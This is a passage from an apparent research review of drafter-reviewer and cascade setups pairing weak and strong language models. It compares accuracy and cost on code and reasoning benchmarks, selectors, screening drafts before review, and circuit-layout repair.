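| Ning and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 43.1% | 78.1% | +35.0 |
| Xiang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 → Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 89.7% | −1.7 |
| Zhang and Shrestha | Average of 12 pairs | 40.7% | 37.2% | −3.5 |

The experiments also disagree when a weaker model reviews a stronger model's program. Weaker reviewers raised the stronger model's score by 5.1 and 7.9 points in Ning and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it by 8.6 points in Xiang and colleagues' and by 4.0 in Zhang and Shrestha's. In all three experiments, the reviewer read the program without running it, made one pass and returned a complete program.

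The type of problem might explain why GPT-5-mini's result from reviewing Flash Lite's drafts on LiveCodeBench differs from Zhang and Shrestha's result. LiveCodeBench's contest problems mostly require a good algorithm, whereas the BigCodeBench tasks that Zhang and Shrestha used require knowledge of software libraries, which a reviewer can't work out by reasoning. But Xiang and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, so this difference doesn't explain their result. They left out the easy problems, which makes the conflict sharper, because GPT-5-mini's advantage rises from 22.8 to about 24 points on the medium and hard problems alone.

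Working alone, Opus left only ten of 116 problems unsolved, so it could have gained at most 8.6 points. That may be why its result is lower than Ning and colleagues', but it doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash did so badly alone.

### A solo score that looks too low

GPT-5-mini solved 74.8% of the easy problems when Ning and colleagues told it to write a program, and 94.7% when they told it to improve an empty function. Because the model did so much better with the second instruction, its solo score of 74.8% probably understates what it can do.

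Chance does not explain the effect of the empty function, because each model scored almost the same in two separate solo runs. The effect is also almost entirely positive, as Gemini Flash solved 468 problems only with the empty function and 16 only without it.

The format of the programs may be one cause. Ning and colleagues' account of the empty function implies that some solo programs had the right algorithm but read or printed data incorrectly.

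On easy problems, GPT-5-mini's solo score was 79% of its score with the empty function. The figure was 75% on medium problems and 55% on hard ones. If formatting faults spoiled a fixed share of otherwise correct programs, this percentage would be the same at every level of difficulty. Formatting could still explain the pattern if the hard problems more often required programs to read and print data, but one would also expect the steep fall on hard problems if the model had put less work into its answer.

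The instructions could have had that effect. The solo instruction was to solve the problem and return only the code. The review instruction was to review the solution "carefully", look for errors and poor logic, and produce an improved version, again returning only code. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash can reason before they answer, and the review instruction may have led them to reason for longer. GPT-4o-mini, an older model without a thinking mode, gained nothing when given the review instruction and an empty function.

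The other two studies made a fairer comparison with the solo model. Xiang and colleagues told the writer to handle edge cases and put correctness first, and they required the same output format from writer and reviewer. Zhang and Shrestha asked the solo model for "sound reasoning" and a complete program with all its imports, and their review instruction set the same requirements for the final program. In both studies, the strong model scored no higher as a reviewer than it did alone.

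Even with matched formats, asking a model to check its work can raise its score. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts. Working alone, it spent 38.5 seconds on each problem, while Opus spent 86.2. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus had already done most of its checking before it answered, so its self-review had nothing left to find. If that's right, a low solo score can partly reflect how little a model checks by default.

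The claim that Ning and colleagues' solo scores are too low is still an inference, because nobody has rerun their solo condition with an instruction that matches the one used for review. Vals AI's scores for the same models, 86.6% and 85.6%, also suggest that the solo scores are too low, but they may come from a different selection of problems and different settings. If the Vals AI scores were the right baseline, review would have lowered the strong models' accuracy by 2.7 and 7.5 points. A weaker model's draft would then have failed to help a strong reviewer with code in all three studies.

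Miller's pair, the other apparent success against a stronger model in code, has a similar weakness because the generalist had thinking turned on only when it reviewed. The pair's lead also depends on which tests are used. It solved six more problems than the generalist alone with the enlarged set of hidden tests, but only one more (147 versus 146) with HumanEval's original tests.

The choice of tests also matters for Ning and colleagues' scores, because they appear to have used only the public ones. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model predicted how its solutions to contest problems would run, then revised them. Revision fixed 17.0% of the failed solutions and broke 1.2% of the working ones when judged by the public tests, but fixed 10.4% and broke 5.0% when judged by the private tests. Public tests can therefore make revision look considerably better than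 it is. They can't explain the low solo scores, though, because lenient tests would have raised those too.

### The number of possible answers

Ning and colleagues hypothesized that a reviewer can easily swap one multiple-choice answer for another but stays close to a drafted program, because programs have countless possible forms. Written mathematics solutions are also open-ended, so if the number of possible answers were decisive, results in mathematics should resemble those in code. For stronger reviewers they roughly did, falling 4.5 points below the reviewers' solo scores in mathematics and 3.5 in code, compared with 1.7 and 2.7 in the two multiple-choice domains. But the mathematics pairs also had the widest gaps between the two models, which would lower their results regardless of the number of possible answers.

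With weaker reviewers, the results for mathematics resemble those for the multiple-choice domains, while the results for code differ. In mathematics, they broke only 8% of the answers that the drafter alone had right, a smaller share than on multiple-choice questions. A large number of possible answers may therefore make a wrong draft harder to correct, but it can't explain why right programs are so easy to break.

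### One fault can fail a whole program

Automatic grading is stricter for programs than for mathematical solutions. A reviewer can rewrite a mathematical solution clumsily and still get credit for the right number, but an unnecessary change to one line can make a correct program fail.

The high break rates in code fit this explanation well, including the cases in which both models had been right alone. Farrag provides more direct evidence from reviewers that wrongly rejected correct programs and proposed changes to them. Of 406 such changes, 335 left a program that still passed its tests, 50 made it fail and 21 produced a program that did not run. The faults in those 21 were trivial. In 17, the reviewer had changed the method's name or return type, and in the other four it had imported a package that wasn't available. After Farrag removed programs that were faulty from the start, 35 of the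 remaining 121 changes (29%) did harm.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen found that models reject more correct programs when they also have to explain and fix the fault. Farrag found a smaller effect in newer models. These models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. With corrected labels, the figures were 3.7% and 5.9%, so asking for a repair still led to a few more unnecessary repairs.

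Strict grading explains why reviewers break correct drafts better than it explains why they fail to fix wrong ones. It does contribute to missed fixes, because a reviewer that abandons a wrong draft must still write a program with no faults. But strict grading applies equally when the model works alone, and it doesn't explain why a wrong draft would lead to worse results than an empty one.

### Structure inherited from the draft

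The best evidence that reviewers inherit a weak draft's structure is Ning and colleagues' comparison of real and empty drafts, which doesn't depend on the solo score. Experiments by Verma and İşcan also support this explanation.

Inheritance also occurs outside code. Qwen3-8B inherited Llama's incomplete list of primes. Ning and colleagues compared programs only with very short multiple-choice answers, so their results don't show that programs constrain a reviewer more than full mathematical solutions do.

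Inheritance also fails to explain some errors. A reviewer that kept the structure of a correct program would usually leave it correct, but in two of the breaks that Xiang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 discarded parts that the program needed. It replaced Opus's sorted list with a heap in one case, and in the other it deleted a check for an edge case from one of its own programs. Keeping too much of a wrong draft and keeping too little of a correct one are separate failures, and an instruction that reduces one could easily increase the other.

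### The availability of tests

The clearest advantage of code is that a computer can run a program and report whether it passed, which doesn't depend on how models read code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes the external signal as "cheapest and sharpest" in code for this reason.

None of the three studies of code gave test results to the reviewer, so tests can't explain why their results disagree. But reports of large gains in programming frequently come from systems that run the code, which can explain why code-check-improve often has a better reputation than solve-review.

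Judging answers by reading alone may work especially poorly in code. Zhang and Shrestha tried an external judge called JEV, which reads both models' independent answers and estimates which is right. Choosing by its estimates beat the stronger model by 2.0 points in code and by 3.7 to 5.5 points in the other three domains. Code had about as much headroom as the other domains, so by a rough calculation JEV captured a quarter of it in code and at least 60% elsewhere. Code was also the only domain in which their own selector did not clearly beat the stronger model, even though it used more features there, including the structure of each program, than in any other domain.

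When tests are available, it may matter less which model writes the draft. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested models of 1 to 3 billion parameters that revised programs after seeing the results of running them. Llama-3.2-3B solved 46.7% of HumanEval alone, 57.3% when it revised its own programs, and 57.1% when it revised drafts from a small Qwen model. On MBPP, the corresponding scores were 59.9%, 67.0% and 67.2%. Using a second model therefore added almost nothing to the gain from revising with test results. Choosing a better model made far more difference. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 85.1% on HumanEval by revising its own programs.

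Some test results help less. Farrag showed reviewers what each program returned on the examples in its task description, and this lowered their false rejections by only 1.5 points. With corrected labels, the estimated reduction was 0.4 points, and the true effect could be zero. In many of the disputed cases, the reviewer's version and the original differed only on inputs that no example covered, such as very large integers or negative numbers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also warns that tests a model writes for its own code tend to share that code's mistakes.

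Execution is also useful outside programming, since Ma and Zhang's models used it to correct answers in competition mathematics. A fair comparison of code and structured reasoning would therefore give both tasks a check of similar quality.

### How far code differs

None of the four explanations covers all the evidence. Strict grading best explains why reviewers break correct programs, and inherited structure best explains why wrong drafts do more harm than empty ones. The number of possible answers explains little beyond these two. Tests matter a great deal in practice, but they are part of the workflow, since a team can program without them or add similar checks to mathematics.

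The word "code" also covers different kinds of tasks. Miller's pair gained about four times as much from review on HumanEval+ as on MBPP+. Farrag's reviewers rejected 8.8% of the HumanEval Python programs labelled correct, but 21.5% of those labelled correct in a set of Java translations of the same problems. Many of those Java programs later proved faulty, for instance because of integer overflow, so part of the difference came from the labels. Variation this large makes a single figure for "code" unreliable, and it would be similarly risky to treat graduate science questions and competition mathematics as one kind of reasoning.

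The best-supported difference is that a weaker reviewer is more dangerous in code than in structured reasoning when it can rewrite the program but cannot run it. Zhang and Shrestha found this in 12 pairs, and Xiang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with much stronger models. The evidence that strong reviewers also respond differently to code is much weaker, because it depends on capability gaps in one study and doubtful solo scores in another.

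### The same problem in three forms

No published experiment seems to vary the type of task, the order of the models and the use of execution feedback together.

| Study | Tasks | Both orders | Reviewer or reviser sees results of running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Shrestha | Mathematics, knowledge, reasoning, code | Yes | No |
| Ning and colleagues | Multiple choice, code | Yes | No |
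| Xiang and colleagues | Code | Yes | No |
| Miller | Code | No | In some versions |
| *Feedback Over Form* | Code | No, but compares self-revision | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, code, routing | No | Not specified |

Adding execution to one of the larger experiments would fill the gap in the table, but it would still compare different problems. A better design would pose each problem in several forms. The prime-counting problem could require a number with a written solution, a choice among four numbers, or a program that gives the count for any limit. The mathematics would be the same in all three, so a difference in how reviewers behave would have to come from the form of the answer.

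Each form would need to be tested with the weak and strong models in both orders, with and without a check. The check would be a few test cases for the program, and could be a calculator that verifies particular intermediate results for the written solution. Each model would also have to work alone with the same instructions, amount of reasoning and checks, and to review an empty draft and its own answers.

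The proposed causes make different predictions about the results:

- If the number of possible answers matters most, reviewers should recover from wrong drafts more often in the multiple-choice form than in either of the others.
- If strict grading matters most, the extra breaks in code should shrink when the score is the share of tests passed, because one small fault would then cost only part of the credit.
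- If inherited structure matters most, a description of the draft's method in words should do less harm than the program itself.
- If tests matter most, code should lose its advantage when the written solutions come with an equally good check.

The experiment would need many problems. In Ning and colleagues' results, replacing an empty draft with a real one changed whether GPT-5-mini solved the problem in 11% of cases. At that rate, the experiment would need about 1,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect in one form of the task. Detecting a 3-point difference between two forms would take about 2,000 problems in each if the samples were separate, but it might need fewer if both forms used the same problems.

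Part of this question could be tested inexpensively by running GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash alone on Ning and colleagues' 1,054 programming problems, with an instruction to reason carefully, check for errors and return a complete program. This would show whether their original solo scores were too low. If the scores rose to about 86%, the apparent benefit of reviewing a weak draft would disappear. If they stayed near 61% and 43%, that would suggest that something about being asked to repair a program helps these models write one, and Zhang and Shrestha's conclusion would need an exception for code.

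## Is the correcting worth its cost?

Reviewing a draft takes a second model call. The same money could pay for a better drafter, an independent second answer, or a quick check that sends only doubtful drafts to the reviewer. To be worth its cost, review therefore has to beat these alternatives as well as the unreviewed draft.

### The price of a fix

Xiang and colleagues recorded the cost and duration of every run in their experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The last column below shows the total cost divided by the number of problems solved.

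| Writer → reviewer | Pass rate | Cost per problem | Seconds per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 91.4% | $0.226 | 86 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 71.6% | $0.190 | 39 | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.312 | 68 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 → Opus | 89.7% | $0.443 | 112 | $0.49 |
| Opus → Opus | 91.4% | $0.389 | 136 | $0.43 |
| Opus → GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.382 | 118 | $0.46 |

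Having Opus review GPT-5.5's drafts cost nearly twice as much as using Opus alone, took 26 seconds longer and solved two fewer problems. Per problem, the draft cost $0.190 and the review $0.253. Solving a problem from scratch with Opus cost $0.226, so the pair would not have been cheaper even if the drafts had been free. Reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts also cost 55% more than having Opus review its own, probably because GPT-5.5's contained more faults.

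Xiang and colleagues calculate that Opus's review cost about $1.40 per net fix and GPT-5.5's self-review about $0.95. Both are cheap compared with a programmer's time. But using Opus instead of GPT-5.5 as the writer solved 23 more of the 116 problems and added only 3.6 cents per problem, or about 18 cents per additional solution.

If GPT-5.5 has to be the writer, "Weak and Strong Language Models as Drafter and Reviewer" recommends Opus as the reviewer when accuracy matters most, and self-review when each problem must be finished within about 70 seconds. Review by Opus led to six more solved problems than self-review, at roughly $2.50 for each of the six, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

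### Paying to read the draft

Zhang and Shrestha found a similar pattern with open-weight models. They measure cost as model size multiplied by the number of tokens read and written, and the table also gives the results with each written token counted four times.

| Method | Cost, relative to the stronger model alone | Cost with written tokens × 4 | Accuracy, relative to the stronger model alone |
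|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews | 2.8 times | 2.2 times | −3.0 points |
| Weaker model reviews | 2.6 times | 2.0 times | −1.6 points |
| Selector | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

Review uses so many tokens because the reviewer reads the whole draft, which on average is longer than everything it reads and writes when it works alone. It then writes 80% to 100% as much as it would alone. Counting each written token as four gives the reading less weight and lowers the relative cost of review, though not in every domain. In code, a review by the stronger model still cost 3.1 times as much as that model's solo answer, compared with at most 2.2 times elsewhere.

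These averages overstate the computation needed by a developer who picks a small drafter, because the weaker model had more parameters than the stronger one in 12 of the 48 pairs. When Mistral-Small-24B drafts for Qwen3-4B, the drafter is six times as large as the reviewer. A tiny drafter would remove most of the computation for drafting but not the computation for reviewing. In the earlier example of a 200-token task and a 600-token draft, the review alone took 1.75 times as much computation as solving the task directly.

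### Choosing between two independent answers

Zhang and Shrestha's selector also uses two model calls, but neither model sees the other's work:

1. Both models answer the question alone.
2. A program collects figures about each answer, such as its length, how probable the model found each token it wrote, and whether the two answers agree. For code, it also analyses the program's structure without running it.
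3. A small classifier estimates the probability that each answer is right. It averages two standard statistical methods, a logistic regression and a set of decision trees.
4. The selector returns the weaker model's answer if that answer has the higher estimate. Otherwise it returns the stronger model's.

The classifier needs almost no computation. The selector was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and 2.7 points more accurate than review by the weaker one. It was significantly better than the stronger reviewer in 34 of the 48 pairs and the weaker reviewer in 28, and significantly worse in none. It was also cheaper in every pair, although the savings nearly disappear when each written token is counted four times. The two models can work at the same time, whereas a reviewer has to wait for the draft.

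The gain over the stronger model alone is much smaller, at 1.2 points. This is about 15% of what a perfect selector would have added, and achieving it nearly doubles the cost. In code the gain was 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.0, so it may be zero.

The selector also needs questions with known answers, because each pair of models has its own classifier. In mathematics and knowledge, Zhang and Shrestha trained it on 1,000 questions per pair. They argue that this adds no burden, since a developer needs such questions anyway to find out which model is stronger. However, that may take far fewer than 1,000 questions when the gap is wide.

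A simple way to choose between two models' answers without knowing which is correct is to pick the one whose tokens had the higher average probability under the model that wrote it. This rule scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. Models can assign very high probability to wrong answers, and two models' probabilities are not on a common scale.

JEV, the external judge that estimates which of two answers is right, did much better, beating the stronger model by 4.1 points on average. It charges $0.04 to $0.21 per 1,000 questions, on top of the price of the two model calls. In a sample of 196 calls, it typically took 0.28 seconds. It is a closed commercial service, so developers cannot train it or run it privately.

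A single model can also use the extra computation for longer reasoning. Thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's solo score by 13.6 points on 500 mathematics problems, a far larger gain than the selector's. With thinking on, the model's reviews grew from about 800 tokens to between 2,900 and 4,000. If its solo answers grew by a similar factor, thinking used more computation than a second call. This result comes from one model in one domain, but it suggests trying longer reasoning before adding a second model.

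### Screening drafts before the review

Reviewing every draft is wasteful if most are already right. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewing work and choosing which model should act next took 32% to 44% of the tokens used by three systems of cooperating models.

Their own system uses Jev, the same judge, to screen each piece of work. Work that Jev passes goes straight to the next step. A language model re-examines the work that Jev flags and either accepts it or writes comments, which another call uses to repair it.

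The saving depends on three numbers: the share of drafts that are faulty (π), the share of faulty drafts that the screen flags (r), and the share of good drafts that it flags by mistake (f). The share that goes to full review is

πr + (1 − π)f.

Suppose 30% of drafts are faulty, and the screen catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Then

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31,

so 31 of every 100 drafts go to full review. Screening saves the other 69 reviews, and it pays if screening a draft costs less than 69% as much as reviewing it. The price in accuracy is that π(1 − r), or 6 faulty drafts in every 100, pass without a review.

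Screening can still raise accuracy, because it also keeps good drafts away from a reviewer that might break them. If the reviewer fixes 60% of the faulty drafts it sees and breaks 10% of the good ones, reviewing all 100 drafts gives

70 + 18 − 7 = 81

right answers. After screening, the reviewer sees 24 faulty drafts and 7 good ones, and the expected total is

70 + 14.4 − 0.7 = 83.7.

This assumes that the reviewer handles flagged drafts as well as it handles other drafts. If the reviewer never made a correct draft wrong, screening would save money but lower accuracy.

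The strong model can do the screening itself if it returns only a score. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) points out that checking a small model's answer this way is much cheaper than generating a new one. The saving comes mainly from written tokens costing more than read ones. With the example's 200-token task and 600-token draft, a strong judge reads 800 tokens and writes one, while a strong solver reads 200 and writes 600. If all tokens cost the same, judging and solving cost about the same. If written tokens cost four times as much, judging costs about 31% as much as solving and 25% as much as a full review, well under the 69% limit.

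Wang, Lou and colleagues tested how well Jev detects faults by planting errors in the work of randomly chosen models.

| Screen | Mathematics: errors caught | Mathematics: false alarms | Code: errors caught | Code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.3% | 4.0% | 91.3% | 6.7% |
| Large language model | 96.7% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 5.3% |
| Small language model (1.7 billion parameters) | 61.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.7% |

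Jev was nearly as good as the large model. When no errors were planted, replacing the large model with Jev cut the whole system's token use by 24% to 29% and its time by 28% to 38%. The small model raised almost no false alarms, but it missed more than a third of the planted errors in mathematics and more than half in code.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, and they can't be used to estimate how many drafts are faulty in normal use. The 90 Django patches from Shen and colleagues' study are a harder test, since every patch had already passed the ordinary tests. If Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort had screened patches for Opus 5.5, each screening would have cost $0.008 and each full review $0.120. Haiku caught 27 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 4 of the 35 correct ones. If one patch in six were faulty, only 18% of patches would go on to Opus, so the screening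 would easily pay for itself. But Haiku would miss half of the faulty patches, about 8 or 9 in every 100 patches screened, and these misses matter more than the screening fee when screening is this cheap.

### Calling the strong model only when the weak one is unsure

A cascade calls the stronger model only when the weaker model's confidence is low. The stronger model then receives the original question without the draft, so the draft's mistakes cannot affect its answer.

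*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces COREA, a cascade of two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The small model outputs an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is too low, COREA passes the question to the large model.

Without training specifically for it, a small model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time, the same as chance. Training the model only to answer correctly did not change this figure. For COREA, the small model answered each training question eight times, and the training also rewarded it for stating a confidence close to the share of those answers that were right. This raised the figure to 72%.

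| Questions | Large model alone | COREA | Cost saved | Questions sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from the training collection | 69.0% | 67.5% | 6.7% | 60% |
| Other mathematics | 79.6% | 77.9% | 21.5% | 36% |
| Science and common sense | 71.4% | 69.7% | 16.8% | 59% |

The savings are modest because every question passed to the large model requires two calls. On the first set of questions, the small model's attempt cost a quarter as much as the large model's, so the cascade could save money only if fewer than about three quarters of the questions were passed on. Those questions were also harder than average, and the large model's attempts at them cost about 13% more. A bigger difference in size between the models would increase the savings.

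Poor confidence estimates can lead to much larger losses than these. When the researchers used the original small model, whose confidence estimates had not been trained, it passed only 9% of the science and common-sense questions to the large model. That cut costs by 65%, but accuracy was 22.6 points below the large model's.

Cascades look better when the budget is too small to use the best model on every question. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models, using nine measures of confidence. Averaged over many budgets, a two-model cascade was 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model affordable at the same budget. The gain was 2.1 to 3.5 points on mathematics and 4.7 to 7.3 on LiveCodeBench. Most of those budgets were too small to use the strongest model on every question, so the results do not show that a cascade beats it. Allowing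 more than two models failed to improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

Bouchard also shows why a good confidence measure may save little. In a cascade, sending a question to the second model helps only when the first model is wrong and the second is right, and the same is true of a reviewer. If the measure mostly reflects how hard a question is, the cascade will send on many questions that both models fail. In a simulation on mathematics, Bouchard kept the measure equally good at detecting the first model's errors but made it depend more on difficulty shared by all the models. Its advantage over sending questions on at random fell from 3.9 points to −1.1.

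### Planners and editors in circuit design

Costs are easier to compare when tools confirm that accepted answers are right. In *Who Plans, Who Edits?*, Dai and Mohammadi (2026) had models repair analog circuit layouts, the detailed drawings manufacturers use to make chips. Engineering tools checked the layout after every edit, so a model could fail to repair it but could not get a faulty layout accepted.

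The three tasks were to fix wrong connections in a converter, fix a rule violation in an oscillator, and restore an amplifier's lost speed and stability. Either one model did the whole repair, or a planner decided what to change and an editor made the changes. The six models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, varied widely in price. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens read, GPT-6 Sol $2 and GPT-5.6 Luna $0.20. The table gives the cost per successful repair, including the cost of failed runs, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

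| Arrangement | Converter | Amplifier | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | $0.28 (5 of 5) | $0.11 (3 of 3) | $0.11 (3 of 3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | $0.42 (5 of 5) | $0.32 (3 of 3) | $0.07 (3 of 3) |
| Astra alone | $1.19 (5 of 5) | $0.27 (3 of 3) | $0.19 (3 of 3) |
| Astra plans, Luna edits | $0.58 (9 of 10) | $0.43 (4 of 4) | $0.58 (3 of 3) |
| Luna plans, Astra edits | $2.18 (3 of 5) | no repairs (0 of 3) | no repairs (0 of 3) |
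| Luna alone | no repairs (0 of 5) | no repairs (0 of 3) | $0.08 (1 of 3) |

Luna, the cheapest model, succeeded in 1 of 11 runs alone and in 16 of 17 when it followed plans from Astra, a stronger model. When Luna planned and Astra edited, they succeeded in only 3 of 11 runs, so the stronger model helped more as planner than as editor.

On all three tasks, the cheapest reliable choice was a mid-priced model working alone. On the converter, dividing the work between two models cost half as much as using Astra alone, but using Sol alone cost half as much again as dividing the work, or about a quarter of Astra's cost. About 81% of the spending on models in a typical run went on reading, which helps explain why adding a second model that also has to study the layout saves so little.

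Dividing the work could also prevent a repair. Working alone, Sol, Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 repaired the amplifier in all nine runs. When they planned for a cheap editor, only one run in ten succeeded. The amplifier's two faults affected each other, and a model with all the evidence could correct both with one change.

Dai and Mohammadi then tried four new faults, twice each. Sol alone repaired six of the eight layouts at $0.10 per repair, but failed both times on the hardest fault, a broken connection. Astra alone repaired seven at $0.42. A controller that started with cheap models and moved to stronger ones after a failure also repaired seven, at $0.46, though it was much cheaper than Astra on the three easier faults. With so few runs, the difference between six and seven repairs means little. The models' roles were also planning and editing in a specialised field, so the results apply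 to review only by analogy.

### When a weak draft can still pay

A weak draft is most likely to pay when a reliable test can accept it without a strong model's help. Suppose the weak model costs w per task, the strong model costs s, and the test costs almost nothing. If the weak model succeeds with probability p, trying it first costs w + (1 − p)s on average. That is less than s when

p > w / s.

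A drafter that costs a twentieth as much as the stronger model needs to solve only one problem in 20 to break even. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 cost 84% as much as Opus but solved only 71.6% of the problems. Trying it first and turning to Opus when it failed would have cost about $0.254 per problem, even with a free and perfect test, compared with $0.226 for Opus alone. This arrangement might still have solved more problems than Opus alone, because the test would have kept any correct program that only GPT-5.5 could write.

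The condition held for rule violations in the circuit repairs, where Dai and Mohammadi's controller tried Luna first, then Sol, then Opus. On new faults of this kind, it cost $0.036 per repair, about a quarter less than Sol alone. But over all the new faults, the controller took 1,018 seconds per repair, compared with 548 for Astra alone, partly because every failed attempt had to be tested with the engineering tools.

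Special knowledge is another reason to keep a small drafter. In the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, the small specialist was already more accurate than the general model, and the pair scored 2 to 6 points higher than the specialist alone. The question is whether that gain justifies calling the general model as well.

Limited access to the strong model is a weak argument for having it review every draft, because it would receive as many requests as if it did all the work itself, and each request would be longer. Cascades and screening reduce the number of requests. COREA sent 36% to 60% of questions to its large model, and screening in the example above would send 31%. A strong model can also make the first attempt and leave the retries to a cheaper one. In Gandhi and colleagues' work on software repositories, this lowered the cost per resolved problem from about 46 to 28 cents, although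 the pair resolved 11 fewer problems than the strong model alone.
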